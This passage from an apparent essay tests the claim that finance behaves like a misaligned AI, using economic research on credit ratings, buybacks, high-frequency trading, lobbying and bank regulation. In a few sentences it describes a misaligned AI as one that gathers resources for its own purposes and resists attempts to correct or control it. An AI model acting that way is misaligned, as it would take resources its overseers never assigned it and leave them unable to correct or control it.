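Before 2008, many investors in mortgage securities judged their risk of losing money by a letter grade from a rating agency such as Moody's. The highest grade, triple-A, was supposed to mean almost no risk. The bank that created a security chose the agency and paid its fee, so a strict agency could lose business to a lenient one. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

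House prices fell much further than most people expected, and some of those downgrades would have happened however careful the agencies had been. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tried to separate bad luck from bad ratings. They compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs, the sliced-up pools of loans, with the output of the agency's own model. The agency had often allowed a bigger triple-A slice than the model implied. These adjustments were largest where the model's triple-A slice was smallest, and the securities with large adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. After accounting for the adjustments and a looser default standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average triple-A slice had only the protection appropriate to BBB, a grade near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy.

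Banks also learned what the agencies looked at. Michael Lewis reports in *The Big Short* (2010) that the agencies used the average credit score of the borrowers in a pool. A pool where everybody scores 615 has the same average as one where half score 550 and half score 680. The second pool will probably have more defaults, because people with very low scores default so much more often. A bank that wanted a good rating cheaply could therefore mix a few strong borrowers with many weak ones.

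The investors who bet against these securities noticed the gap by reading about the loans themselves. Most other investors found out in 2007, when the agencies began downgrading large numbers of securities.

### Private equity and nursing homes

A private equity firm buys companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell them at a profit a few years later. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that such firms had bought. Patients and their families wanted good care. So did the government, which pays for many short stays through Medicare, its insurance programme for older people.

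Patients at the nursing homes that private equity firms bought might have been more or less ill than patients elsewhere, so a simple comparison of death rates would be misleading. Gupta and colleagues instead compared homes before and after their sale. They also looked at how close patients lived to a home owned by private equity. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so distance affects where they go, but it should have little to do with how ill they are.

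Economists estimated that going to a nursing home owned by a private equity firm made a Medicare patient about 10 per cent more likely to die during a short stay or in the 90 days afterwards. That implied roughly 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. Nursing assistants provided fewer hours of care per patient, and the homes spent more on rent, interest and fees to their new owners. Medicare's spending per patient rose by 11 per cent. The version of the paper published in 2024 puts the rise in deaths at 11 per cent, but describes the effects as nuanced, with harm to a subset of patients. The method measures the effect only on people whose choice of home depended on distance.

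Unlike in the other three cases, no measure misled the owners, who wanted profit and measured it. The government, however, relied on a proxy. It paid for days of care and inspected homes for compliance with the rules, but neither shows whether a patient would have lived longer somewhere else. Medicare's own records contained that information, but it took a team of academics to extract it.

### The case for shareholder value

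O'Reilly mainly objects to companies in general using the share price as a target. The doctrine of shareholder value has a better defence than that history suggests. In a 1970 article, Friedman told executives to make as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom, and without deception or fraud. By that standard, the unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo violated the doctrine. Friedman also thought that an executive who spends the company's money on good causes is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, without having been elected.

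Michael Jensen later added that a manager who has to serve everyone can excuse almost any failure. The manager can say that profits fell because the money went to the workers, or that workers lost their jobs for the sake of the customers. Judging managers by a single number makes failure much harder to hide. This is a serious objection to replacing one goal with several, as O'Reilly recommends for AI.

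But the same branch of economics produced Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that strongly rewarding one measure does harm when much of what matters can't be measured. Neither argument holds in every case. A single target does least damage where laws already prevent or put a price on the harm a company could do, and where customers can easily judge what they are getting, as they usually can with bread but often can't with a nursing home.

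The law gives companies more discretion than either side tends to suggest. LaCroix and Bengio note that no American statute requires a company to maximise profit, although many commentators read a 2010 Delaware case, *eBay v. Newmark*, as making shareholders' wealth the only permissible aim. In practice, American courts rarely overrule an executive who claims that treating workers well will pay off eventually. A 2019 Canadian law states that directors may, but need not, consider employees, pensioners, creditors, consumers, governments and the environment.

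### What shareholders want and what the price measures

Hart and Zingales (2017) make a sharper criticism in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, because they accept that companies should serve their shareholders. Friedman advised leaving charity to shareholders, which works well enough because a shareholder's donation does as much good as the company's would. But this approach fails when the company can prevent a harm much more cheaply than anyone can repair it later. For example, a shareholder who dislikes gun violence can't undo it by donating the profits from a shop's sales of ammunition magazines.

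Suppose a factory can save $10 million by dumping waste in a river, which does $30 million of damage to people downstream. Its 100 shareholders each own 1 per cent, so each would gain $100,000. They care about a stranger's loss only one-hundredth as much as their own, so the damage counts as a loss of $300,000 to each of them. They would all vote against dumping if asked, but a manager who maximises the share price will dump the waste.

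Hart and Zingales also explain why the market won't correct this. Suppose a buyer who plans to dump the waste offers a higher price for the shares. Each shareholder knows that their 1 per cent will hardly affect whether the takeover succeeds, so they have little reason to refuse. The company ends up with an owner who does what almost none of the previous owners wanted. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and propose that shareholders vote on company policy more often.

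If they are right, the share price is a flawed proxy even for shareholders' interests. But their remedy is limited because, according to O'Reilly, little more than half of Americans own any shares, and the richest own most of them. People who are affected by a company but own no shares in it would still depend on the consciences of its shareholders.

### Do companies pay out too much?

The dispute about shareholder value often centres on buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors. O'Reilly relies on figures from the economist William Lazonick. Between 2004 and 2013, the companies in the Fortune 500 spent $3.4 trillion on buybacks, or 51 per cent of their profits. Another 35 per cent went on dividends, which supposedly left only 14 per cent to reinvest.

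That last step is a mistake, because profit is what remains after a company has paid for research, training and wages. For example, a company might have $200 million left after all its other costs, spend $100 million of it on research and, ignoring tax, report the other $100 million as profit. If it then pays $86 million to shareholders, it has kept 14 per cent of its profit, but it has spent on research or kept $114 million of the original $200 million.

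Fried and Wang (2019), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, add that companies also bring in money and other resources by issuing new shares. From 2007 to 2016, the companies in the S&P 500 paid out 96 per cent of their profits. For all American public companies, payouts minus new shares came to only 41 per cent of profits. The second figure is lower partly because it includes smaller companies, many of which raise more than they pay out. Including them is part of the argument, because an investor who receives cash from an old company can put it into a new one.

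Fried and Wang's count has its own weakness, because it includes shares that companies give to employees as pay or use to buy other companies, even though these shares bring in no cash. The count also matters little to someone who has lost a job at the old company and can't move to where the new one is hiring.

Payouts have continued to grow. S&P 500 companies spent a record $942.5 billion on buybacks and about $630 billion on dividends in 2024, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. Buybacks in the twelve months to September 2025 were about $1.02 trillion. These figures have the same problem as Lazonick's because they don't subtract the new shares that companies issued. The United States does subtract new shares when it calculates the 1 per cent tax it has charged on buybacks since 2023.

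Buyback totals don't show why managers bought the shares. In *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) used analysts' forecasts of earnings per share to investigate this. If a company earns $100 million and has 50 million shares, it earns $2.00 a share. If analysts expected $2.02, the company can meet the forecast by buying back 1 per cent of its shares, without selling any more products.

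Almeida and colleagues compared companies that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback with companies that would have just beaten it. The two groups were in nearly the same position, but those about to miss were much more likely to buy back shares, and they later cut employment and investment. Their managers seem to have given up spending that might have made the company more valuable in order to raise a measure of its value by a cent or two.

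## Does finance take more wealth than it creates, and who gets it?

A bad measure can cost people money without making anyone rich, as Wells Fargo's empty accounts did. The fourth premise of the case against finance is the stronger claim that people in finance gain wealth by taking it from those they should serve. Some certainly have, but it is much harder to say how much they take compared with what finance contributes, and the answer depends on what one thinks would exist in its place.

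### Profit from knowing first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a trader can make a large profit from information that has no value to the community as a whole. The example is an imaginary community that lives on corn. Everyone has 100 units now. Next year each person will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a 60 per cent chance, or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn today. A claim on one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out after a good harvest and 0.5 if it pays out after a bad one, because corn will be scarcer then.

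Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Their 80 bad-harvest claims are worthless, but nobody else knows it, so they sell them for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units and spend that on 40 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 133 more good-harvest claims. Next year they have 333 units instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so all 133 units come from their neighbours.

If everyone had learned the news at the same time, nobody would have bought a bad-harvest claim, and each person would have had 200 units, the same as without the news. So the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a lot to be the only one who had it.

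The result changes when people can use the news to change what they produce. Hirshleifer next lets each person plant one unit of today's corn as a crop that yields 2.5 extra units only if the harvest is good, or as one that yields 2.5 extra only if it is bad. At the original prices, the bad-harvest crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units today and the other is worth 0.75, so everyone plants for a bad harvest. If a forecast of a good harvest becomes public, they all switch, and each has 2.5 more units to eat. But someone who alone knows the forecast still plants the useless bad-harvest crop, because they can sell the claims on it for 1.25.

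The social value therefore comes from spreading the news in time for people to use it. Traders help with this because, as Hirshleifer points out, someone who has bought good-harvest claims can profit by announcing what they know, which raises the price. Farmers can use the news if it comes a month before planting. If it comes only a second before everyone would have heard anyway, they can't, and the trader's profit is purely a transfer.

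Hirshleifer distinguishes this foreknowledge from discovery, which means learning something that would never have become known on its own, such as the properties of a material. Both can pay equally well. An analyst who works out that a company's accounts are fraudulent is closer to a discoverer, while one who gets tomorrow's earnings announcement tonight has only foreknowledge.

### What counts as extraction

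O'Reilly's maxim is that companies must create more value than they capture. To test whether a company is extractive, meaning that it captures more than it creates, we need to know what other people received, what they paid, and what people outside the deal lost.

Suppose a bank charges a couple $100 to arrange a loan. Arranging it costs the bank $40, and the couple would have paid up to $150. The bank makes $60 and the couple are $50 better off than they would be without the loan, so by that comparison the bank has extracted nothing. But suppose that in a more competitive town another lender would have charged $45. Compared with that, the couple have lost $55. Economists call this kind of excess charge a rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep someone supplying the service. The bank's profit is $60 in both comparisons, so we can't tell from the profit alone which one to use.

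People can also extract wealth through a company that makes a loss. O'Reilly cites work by the economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer on what they called bankruptcy for profit. For example, the owners of a thrift put in $5 million, make reckless loans that look profitable for a few years, and pay themselves $8 million in dividends. The thrift then fails, owing its depositors $40 million more than it has. The owners are $3 million ahead, and the deposit insurance fund pays the $40 million.

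O'Reilly's comparison of profits with jobs also can't show whether finance takes more wealth than it creates. In the mid-2020s, finance and insurance still employed about 4 per cent of American workers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll figures, and financial companies earned roughly a fifth to a quarter of domestic corporate profits in the national accounts. That share is a little lower than the one O'Reilly gave in 2017 and much lower than the peak of nearly 40 per cent in 2007. But profits are a return on capital, and banks, like pipeline companies, earn a lot per worker because they need a lot of capital and relatively few people.

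### Two cents on the dollar

The economist Thomas Philippon tried to measure what finance costs its users. The unit cost of finance is

unit cost = income of the finance industry ÷ assets it creates and looks after

The income is wages plus profits. The assets include the debts of households and non-financial companies, the shares those companies have issued, and safe, liquid holdings such as bank deposits. Philippon counts them on the books of the households and companies that use finance, so a mortgage that passes through five firms on its way to a pension fund counts only once.

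*Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2015) estimates the American unit cost at 1.5 to 2 per cent a year over about 130 years. On average, savers earn up to 2 percentage points less than borrowers pay. On the couple's $300,000 mortgage at 6 per cent, a 2-point gap would be about $6,000 in the first year.

The unit cost of finance has changed surprisingly little, even though bankers began the period with ledgers and telegraphs and ended it with computers. In an earlier draft, Philippon even reported that the cost had risen over the previous thirty years. *The FinTech Opportunity* (Philippon, 2016) extended the series to 2015 and found only a marginal fall after the financial crisis. Unlike shops, financial firms apparently didn't pass on much of what they saved through information technology.

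Lending a dollar to a poor family or a new company takes more work than lending it to a large, well-known company, and finance has been doing more of this harder lending. Philippon adjusted for this by giving such assets more weight, which lowers the estimated cost but doesn't produce a significant decline over time.

The way fund managers charge may explain part of the puzzle. A manager who takes 1 per cent of a $100 million portfolio earns $1 million. If share prices double, the fee becomes $2 million for much the same work, and the unit cost stays at 1 per cent. Greenwood and Scharfstein's *The Growth of Finance* (2013) attributes a sizeable part of the industry's expansion since 1980 to asset management fees, which rose mainly because the assets became more valuable. Philippon thinks there was too little competition to force the percentage down, and notes that the eight largest American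 banking organisations increased their share of the country's bank assets from 22.3 to 35.5 per cent between 1988 and 1997.

*Deregulation and Financial Intermediation Cost* (Bazot, 2023) found that the unit cost of finance fell in most of 15 countries, especially where it had been high in the 1970s, but stagnated in the United States and Britain. Bazot suggests weaker competition as one reason for the stagnation. *Unit Cost of Financial Intermediation in Japan, 1954–2020* (Gunji, Ono and colleagues, 2023) found a long-run decline in Japan. Japanese finance supplied more services while its income stagnated, because asset management failed to take off and banks earned less from the gap between the interest they charged and the interest they paid.

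So the cost of finance need not be 2 per cent. In Philippon's model, people would give up 8.7 per cent of their consumption to bring it down to 1 per cent. That is a very large gain, but it compares American finance with a cheaper version of itself. It doesn't show that anyone would be better off without finance, which could be overpriced and still worth buying.

Finance has also stopped growing as a share of American GDP. *The Evolution of Financial Services in the United States* (Greenwood, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025) reports that it contributed 4.8 per cent of GDP in 1980, 7.6 per cent in 2006 and about 7 per cent since the financial crisis. At a unit cost of 2 per cent, a 7 per cent share corresponds to assets worth three and a half times GDP.

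### What finance pays

Some of the money goes to people who work in finance. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) tracks American finance pay from 1909 to 2006. Pay was high in the 1920s, fell after the Depression and the Second World War, and stayed close to pay in other industries until about 1980.

Average pay can rise even if nobody's salary does. Suppose a bank has 50 tellers earning $30,000 and 50 analysts earning $90,000, for an average of $60,000. If cash machines replace 25 of the tellers, the average becomes $70,000. In *Finance, productivity, and distribution*, Philippon attributes the rise after 1980 partly to the automation of low-skilled jobs and the hiring of more highly skilled people.

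Philippon and Reshef therefore compared workers with the same education. Until 1990 finance paid them about the same as other industries did. By 2006 it paid them 50 per cent more, and top executives in finance earned 250 per cent more than executives elsewhere. Finance jobs had also become riskier, which could account for about half of the increase in the average premium, and the growth of financial firms could account for about a fifth of the executives' premium. It is reasonable to suspect that much of the large unexplained remainder was rent. Consistent with this, pay was high when regulation was light and low when it was tighter, although lighter regulation may also have made the work more complicated.

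High pay is extraction only if it exceeds what the worker adds for other people. Employers can't be relied on to make that comparison. A trader who reliably gets the news first may be worth a $2 million salary to the firm while adding nothing for anyone outside it.

### Races that last millionths of a second

Modern share trading has an almost pure example of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 changes in Chicago, related shares and funds around the world can briefly still be traded at out-of-date prices. Every fast trading firm can see this, and the first to get its order in trades at the old price with someone who was a few millionths of a second too slow to cancel their order.

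Economists had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data record only the winners. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The records covered the 350 largest British companies on 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages. Races were clearly identifiable in these records because several traders tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some of them failed.

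There were about 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the fastest loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A race was worth about £2 on average, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. Scaled up to the world's stock markets, the prizes come to around $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how strictly one defines a race.

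Investors pay indirectly, through a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Anyone who offers to buy or sell shares at a stated price risks losing to a faster firm when news arrives, so they widen the gap to cover the loss. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost to investors at about half a basis point, which is 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They estimate that exchanges could cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent if they collected all the orders that arrive in a short interval and processed them together, instead of one at a time. Being a millionth of a second ahead would then no longer matter.

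O'Reilly quotes Michael Lewis's complaint that the stock market is rigged, while a lobbyist for the fast traders called widespread racing a myth. Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. The tax matters little to ordinary savers planning for retirement, but it costs large investors significant sums and gives a handful of firms a strong reason to keep the rules as they are. Overall, computerised trading also made trading cheaper than it was when people shouted orders on an exchange floor, and the tax offsets only part of that saving.

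This is the best evidence of extraction in finance, because nobody can use the information to make anything in those few microseconds. But the races in shares are worth only about $5 billion a year worldwide, or about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly $2 trillion that American finance alone earns. Traders also race in other markets, such as bonds and currencies, but even if the total were several times $5 billion, nearly all of the industry's income would still need another explanation.

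### Can a country have too much finance?

Another approach is to ask whether economies grow faster when they have more finance. Countries with more credit relative to GDP in 1960 grew faster over the next 35 years. But as Philippon points out, the relationship comes from countries where finance was not very developed. Among the mostly rich members of the OECD, the link is not significant.

Jean-Louis Arcand, Enrico Berkes and Ugo Panizza (2015), in *Too Much Finance?*, went further and looked for a point at which more credit starts to do harm. They let growth depend on credit and on its square:

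growth = b × credit − c × credit² + other influences

If b and c are both positive, more credit helps up to b/2c and hurts after that. Arcand and colleagues estimated that the turning point comes when credit to households and companies reaches about 100 per cent of GDP. The United States and many other rich countries are well above that.

Finance in rich countries could still do more good than harm overall, although people often conclude the opposite. Suppose b is 2 and c is 1, with credit measured as a multiple of GDP. Credit of 1 then adds 1 to a country's growth, and credit of 1.5 adds 0.75. The extra credit has done harm, but the country with 1.5 is still growing faster than it would with no credit. On this curve, the total contribution doesn't become negative until credit exceeds twice GDP.

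William Cline (2015), in *Too Much Finance, or Statistical Illusion?*, argued that the turning point isn't real. Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones by catching up. Rich countries also have more of nearly everything, including credit, so in a regression credit may appear to cause a slowdown that comes from being rich. Cline ran the same kind of test on doctors, telephone lines and research technicians, and found that a country could apparently have too many of those as well. Hardly anyone believes that extra doctors slow an economy down, so the test looks unreliable.

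Arcand and colleagues published a reply defending their result. Their regressions already controlled for how rich each country was at the start, so Cline's explanation works only if they did so inadequately. Cline's exercise still casts serious doubt on treating 100 per cent as a known limit, but much less on the simpler observation that more credit hasn't reliably brought more growth in rich countries.

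The use of credit may matter more than the amount. Philippon cites research across countries in which lending to companies predicted higher incomes but lending to households didn't. Since 1980, most of the growth in American credit has gone to households, largely for property. If two couples are bidding for the only house for sale in a village, and a bank lets each of them borrow $50,000 more, the price may rise by $50,000. The seller gains and the bank earns interest on a bigger loan, but the village has no more houses and the buyers have a larger debt. Where builders can respond to higher prices, some of the extra credit does produce houses.

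### A bill for $22.7 trillion

*Overcharged*, a 2016 Roosevelt Institute report by Gerald Epstein and Juan Antonio Montecino, estimated that American finance would cost the country between $12.9 trillion and $22.7 trillion more than it should from 1990 to 2023. The total includes rents in the form of excessive pay and profits, growth lost because finance drew people and money away from better uses, and the damage from the 2008 crisis.

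Critics of finance like to quote the larger number, which depends heavily on how the economy is assumed to have grown without the crisis. Suppose output is about $15 trillion a year and stays 5 per cent below its old trend for ten years. The loss is $7.5 trillion. But a housing boom had inflated output before the crisis, so the old trend may never have been sustainable. If output would have been 3 per cent below that trend anyway, the loss from the crisis is only $3 trillion. The crisis is the largest part of the cost Epstein and Montecino estimate, and it accounts for most of the gap between their two totals.

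The sum also mixes two kinds of loss. When a fund manager charges a client $1,000 too much, the client loses $1,000 and the manager gains it. When a crisis puts a bricklayer out of work for a year, nobody gets the houses that weren't built. The total roughly shows how much people outside finance lost, but exaggerates how much poorer the whole country became.

The imagined alternative is a cheaper, safer and smaller financial system that supplies all the useful services of the real one. Someone who thinks such a system is achievable can fairly call the difference an overcharge. But the total isn't finance's costs minus its benefits, so people who cite it as proof that finance takes more than it creates have misread it.

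### Where finance made people richer

Changes in US state banking laws created something close to an experiment on the benefits of banking. For much of the twentieth century, many states stopped banks from opening branches across the state, which protected small local banks from competition. Most dropped the restrictions between the 1970s and the early 1990s. Because they did so in different years, *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan, 1996) could compare each state's growth before and after its reform with growth in states that had not reformed at the time.

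After the reforms, income per person grew faster by between half a percentage point and a little over one point a year, which is a large effect if it lasts. Banks didn't lend noticeably more, but they made fewer bad loans, so Jayaratne and Strahan concluded that the gain came from choosing borrowers better. This agrees with Philippon's view that finance helps growth mainly by sending money to the right places.

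The size of the effect is doubtful. States might have reformed when their economies were about to recover anyway. Rocco Huang (2008) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, which should have had similar prospects, and found that growth clearly accelerated after only 5 of 23 reforms. Better banking probably helped some states, but it is unlikely to have added a full percentage point to growth in all of them.

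The evidence from Kenya concerns a much simpler service, M-PESA, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. It lets people store money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. Users deposit and withdraw cash through local agents, many of them shopkeepers. A worker in Nairobi who had once sent cash home with a bus driver could now send money by phone in seconds.

Tavneet Suri and William Jack (2016), in *The Long-run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, compared households in places where the number of M-PESA agents had grown quickly with households where it had grown less. They estimated that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of Kenyan households, out of poverty and helped about 185,000 women move from farming into business as their main work. Families with M-PESA could save more easily and get help from relatives when a crop failed or someone fell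 ill. The comparison would be misleading if agents had opened in places that were about to prosper anyway, a possibility Suri and Jack tried to rule out.

Safaricom makes a lot of money from M-PESA. Its customers may well pay more than they would if it had stronger competitors, but they may also be far better off than when they sent cash with a bus driver. M-PESA is one of the most useful financial inventions of the century, so high profits alone don't show that a financial company takes more wealth than it creates.

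Investors in ordinary funds have gained too. The Investment Company Institute, the American fund industry's trade association, reports that the average investor in a share-based mutual fund paid 1.04 per cent a year in fees in 1996 and 0.40 per cent in 2024. Over 30 years, $100,000 earning 6 per cent a year before fees grows to about $427,000 at the 1996 fee and about $513,000 at the 2024 fee.

Index funds deserve much of the credit. They hold all the shares in an index and don't pay anyone to pick the best ones. Picking used to cost much more than it was worth to the client. In *Asset Management Fees and the Growth of Finance*, Malkiel (2013) asked whether rising fees had brought investors higher returns or made markets more efficient, and found support for neither. Funds that picked shares did worse than index funds by about the difference in fees.

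Cheap funds haven't made finance cheap overall, because more expensive products have also become more popular. Conversable Economist's *The US Financial Services Industry* (2025) quotes Greenwood and colleagues, who describe fees as a barbell, with very low charges for traditional funds at one end and high charges for hedge funds and private equity at the other. Philippon had hoped that competition from new technology firms would eliminate the high charges. *Why FinTech Failed*, an arpitrage essay by one of Philippon's colleagues, concludes that this effort has basically failed so far.

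### Who receives the money

Showing that finance takes more wealth than it creates isn't enough to show that it is a misaligned AI. Such an AI gathers resources for its own purposes, so if finance does the same, some of the wealth should end up serving a purpose that isn't any person's. We can look for this by tracing where the wealth goes.

Employees receive a large part of it. New York State's comptroller estimated the average 2024 bonus in New York City's securities industry at $244,700. According to research that Philippon cites, people in finance accounted for about a quarter of the increase in the top 1 per cent's share of American income between 1979 and 2005. They spend the money on houses, school fees and other things they want, so it serves human purposes.

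Owners receive the profits. The big American banks are public companies, and many of their shares belong to funds that invest other people's savings. Some of the profits therefore return to the public, as defenders of finance argue, but in very unequal amounts. The Federal Reserve's distributional accounts show that in 2025 the richest 1 per cent of American households owned about half of all shares and mutual funds, the richest tenth about 87 per cent, and the poorer half about 1 per cent.

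Suppose banks overcharge their customers by $100 billion a year, and the poorer half of households pay $20 billion of it. If all the money goes to shareholders in proportion to what they own, the poorer half get back about $1 billion. That leaves them $19 billion worse off, and most of that goes to people who were already rich. The figures for shares leave out workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately and which middle-income households own much more of. Including pensions would make the split less unequal, but many of the poorest households have no pension savings either.

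Pension savers own shares in banks through their funds, but they also pay for some of the most expensive services in finance. Greenwood and colleagues think the growth of pension funds has increased demand for high-fee investments. A typical private fund has charged 2 per cent of the money it manages each year and 20 per cent of the profit. If a pension fund invests $100 million and earns 10 per cent before fees, the manager takes $2 million and then a fifth of the remaining $8 million, or $3.6 million in total. The pension fund keeps a return of 6.4 per cent, the same as it would get from an index fund that earned 6.45 per cent and charged 0.05 per cent.

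The trustees choose to do this because they have promised more in pensions than cheap investments seem likely to deliver, and they hope the private manager will make up the difference. If the manager does, the teachers in the pension plan gain and the fee was worth paying. If not, the manager still makes a fortune, and the teachers or taxpayers have to cover the shortfall.

The government takes a share through taxes, and in some years it receives much more than that. The national accounts include the Federal Reserve's profits in the finance industry's total, so O'Reilly's comparison of profits with jobs includes them too. For 2016, the Federal Reserve paid about $92 billion of its profits to the US Treasury, so that money did not enrich Wall Street. Higher interest rates later turned the profits into losses, which reached about $114 billion in 2023. Taxpayers also bear some of the industry's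 losses when governments rescue banks.

### Is any of it nobody's?

Some wealth is harder to trace to a person because an institution seems to hold it for itself, but the chain of ownership still ends with people who can spend the money. When a bank keeps its profits instead of paying them out, its shares become more valuable, and the shareholders can sell them. Vanguard's funds own the company, and investors own the funds.

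Money that grows under a dead person's rules comes closer. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young tradesmen at interest. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years, when the city was to spend £100,000 on public works and let the rest grow for another hundred years. For most of those two centuries, nobody alive had chosen the goal, and nobody could spend the whole fund. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's to more than $2 million. The two hundred years then ended, and people spent the money on education and other public causes. The funds had served Franklin's purpose throughout, and neither fund acted to prolong itself.

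Perpetual foundations and university endowments have no such end date, and their managers may care more about the size of the fund than about what it pays for. This fault is real but familiar, and it lies with the managers, who like running a large fund. Their trustees could tell them to spend more.

In most of these cases, the conflict is between people. Borrowers want lower interest rates than bank shareholders do, home buyers want lower prices than sellers do, and pension fund members want lower fees than their fund's manager does. Markets also give more weight to people who bring more wealth to them, so the richer side often does well without cheating. Describing these conflicts as a machine's hostility to humanity hides the fact that some people benefit greatly from them.

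The speed race is an exception. Firms spend part of what they win on microwave links, undersea cables, special computer chips and skilled engineers. This makes the engineers and equipment makers better off, but their work could have gone into something useful, and it produces only a lead of a few microseconds that a rival will soon erase. If all the firms slowed down equally, the same ones could win the same races and keep more of the prize, but any firm that slowed down alone would stop winning. This spending results from several firms each trying to be first, and it doesn't serve anyone's purpose or any purpose the market might have.

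## Can governments still correct or shut down financial institutions?

The firms that win the speed races have a strong reason to oppose any rule that would end the races. The fifth premise of the case against finance is that it resists this kind of correction. O'Reilly goes further and writes that the machine "resists all attempts to bring it back under control".

Banks and their staff can work to stop a reform. A reform can also fail because thousands of investors react to it separately, without any of them trying to stop it. Only deliberate opposition looks much like an AI protecting its goal.

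### Lobbying before 2008

Two large American mortgage lenders, Ameriquest and Countrywide, spent $20.5 million and $8.7 million respectively on political donations and lobbying between 2002 and 2006, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. They wanted to defeat laws against predatory lending. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) investigated whether lenders that lobbied lent differently from those that didn't.

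American lobbyists must file reports that list the issues they worked on. Igan and colleagues matched these reports to records of about 90 per cent of the country's mortgage lending. This let them separate lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules from those that lobbied only on other matters, such as money laundering. They also adjusted for each lender's size, its borrowers' incomes and conditions in each city and year.

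The average mortgage was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income, and for lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules, the ratio was about 0.15 higher. For someone earning $60,000, that is an extra $9,000 of debt. Lobbying on other financial issues was not associated with larger loans. When a state passed its own law against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied most cut their loans by more than other lenders did, presumably because they had been taking more risk. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in cities where the lobbying lenders had expanded fastest.

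That October, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to put public money into struggling financial companies. Fewer than 1 per cent of the lenders in the data received any. Lobbying on mortgage rules raised a lender's chance of receiving TARP money by about 7 percentage points, and the lenders that had lobbied received almost 60 per cent of it.

Igan and colleagues warn against concluding that lobbying caused the risky loans, because a lender that already plans to make such loans has more to gain from fighting limits on them. They also report that 93 per cent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law. But well over 90 per cent of all bills in Congress fail, so this figure is not proof of the lenders' power.

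There is better evidence that connections affected the size of the rescues. The 2008 election fell in the middle of them, and *The politics of bailouts* (Vukovic, 2021) compares companies linked to candidates who narrowly won with companies linked to candidates who narrowly lost. Luck probably decides a race won by less than 1 per cent, so the two groups of companies should be similar. Among companies that received TARP money, a link to a narrow winner increased the amount by about 13 per cent.

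Still, lobbying can't be a reliable way to buy policy. The lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars on mortgage issues in eight years, while TARP gave financial institutions $372 billion. If lobbying reliably brought returns that large, banks should have spent far more on it. An essay in American Affairs describes research that treats political spending more like an entry fee, which lets a company take part without improving its chances of getting the policy it wants.

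The lenders' lobbying didn't save them either. Ameriquest closed in 2007, and Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America in 2008. Igan and colleagues found that the lobbying lenders loosened their standards most in 2005–07, when signs of trouble were becoming visible, and increasingly sold their loans to others. The lenders may have believed their loans were safe, but this looks more like managers taking short-term profits than companies trying to survive.

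### Moving between banks and government

Bankers also influence policy by taking government jobs. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary when Congress created TARP, had been chief executive of Goldman Sachs. Vukovic cites a study in which Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that the shares of firms with connections to Timothy Geithner rose unusually fast when Barack Obama chose him as the next Treasury secretary. Investors evidently expected those connections to be valuable. They could be valuable even without corruption, because officials in a crisis tend to ask people they know for advice.

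In a 2014 study of American bank regulators' careers, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, perhaps because banks then needed people who understood the rules. This counts against the idea that regulators commonly go easy on banks in the hope of a job there later, since one might then expect more of them to move when enforcement was lax. But regulators who have spent years among bankers may still come to think like them.

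### Lindblom's prison

In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how markets can deter reform without any lobbying (summarised in Farrelly 2007, *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*). A government can't compel people to invest or to hire more workers, so it has to offer them incentives. Politicians don't try to double the minimum wage overnight, for example, because they know that employers might cut jobs and investors might take their money abroad.

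Suppose 1,000 investors each earn 8 per cent a year from a factory at home and could earn 7 per cent abroad. A new law against river pollution cuts their return at home to 6 per cent. Some of the investors may have voted for the law, but each will earn more by building their next factory abroad. The country loses jobs just as it would if they had agreed to punish the government.

Sometimes owners do act together. YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power* uses the term "capital strike" for owners withholding investment and promising to resume it in return for a change in policy, and distinguishes this from ordinary disinvestment, as when a carmaker lays off workers because fewer people want its cars.

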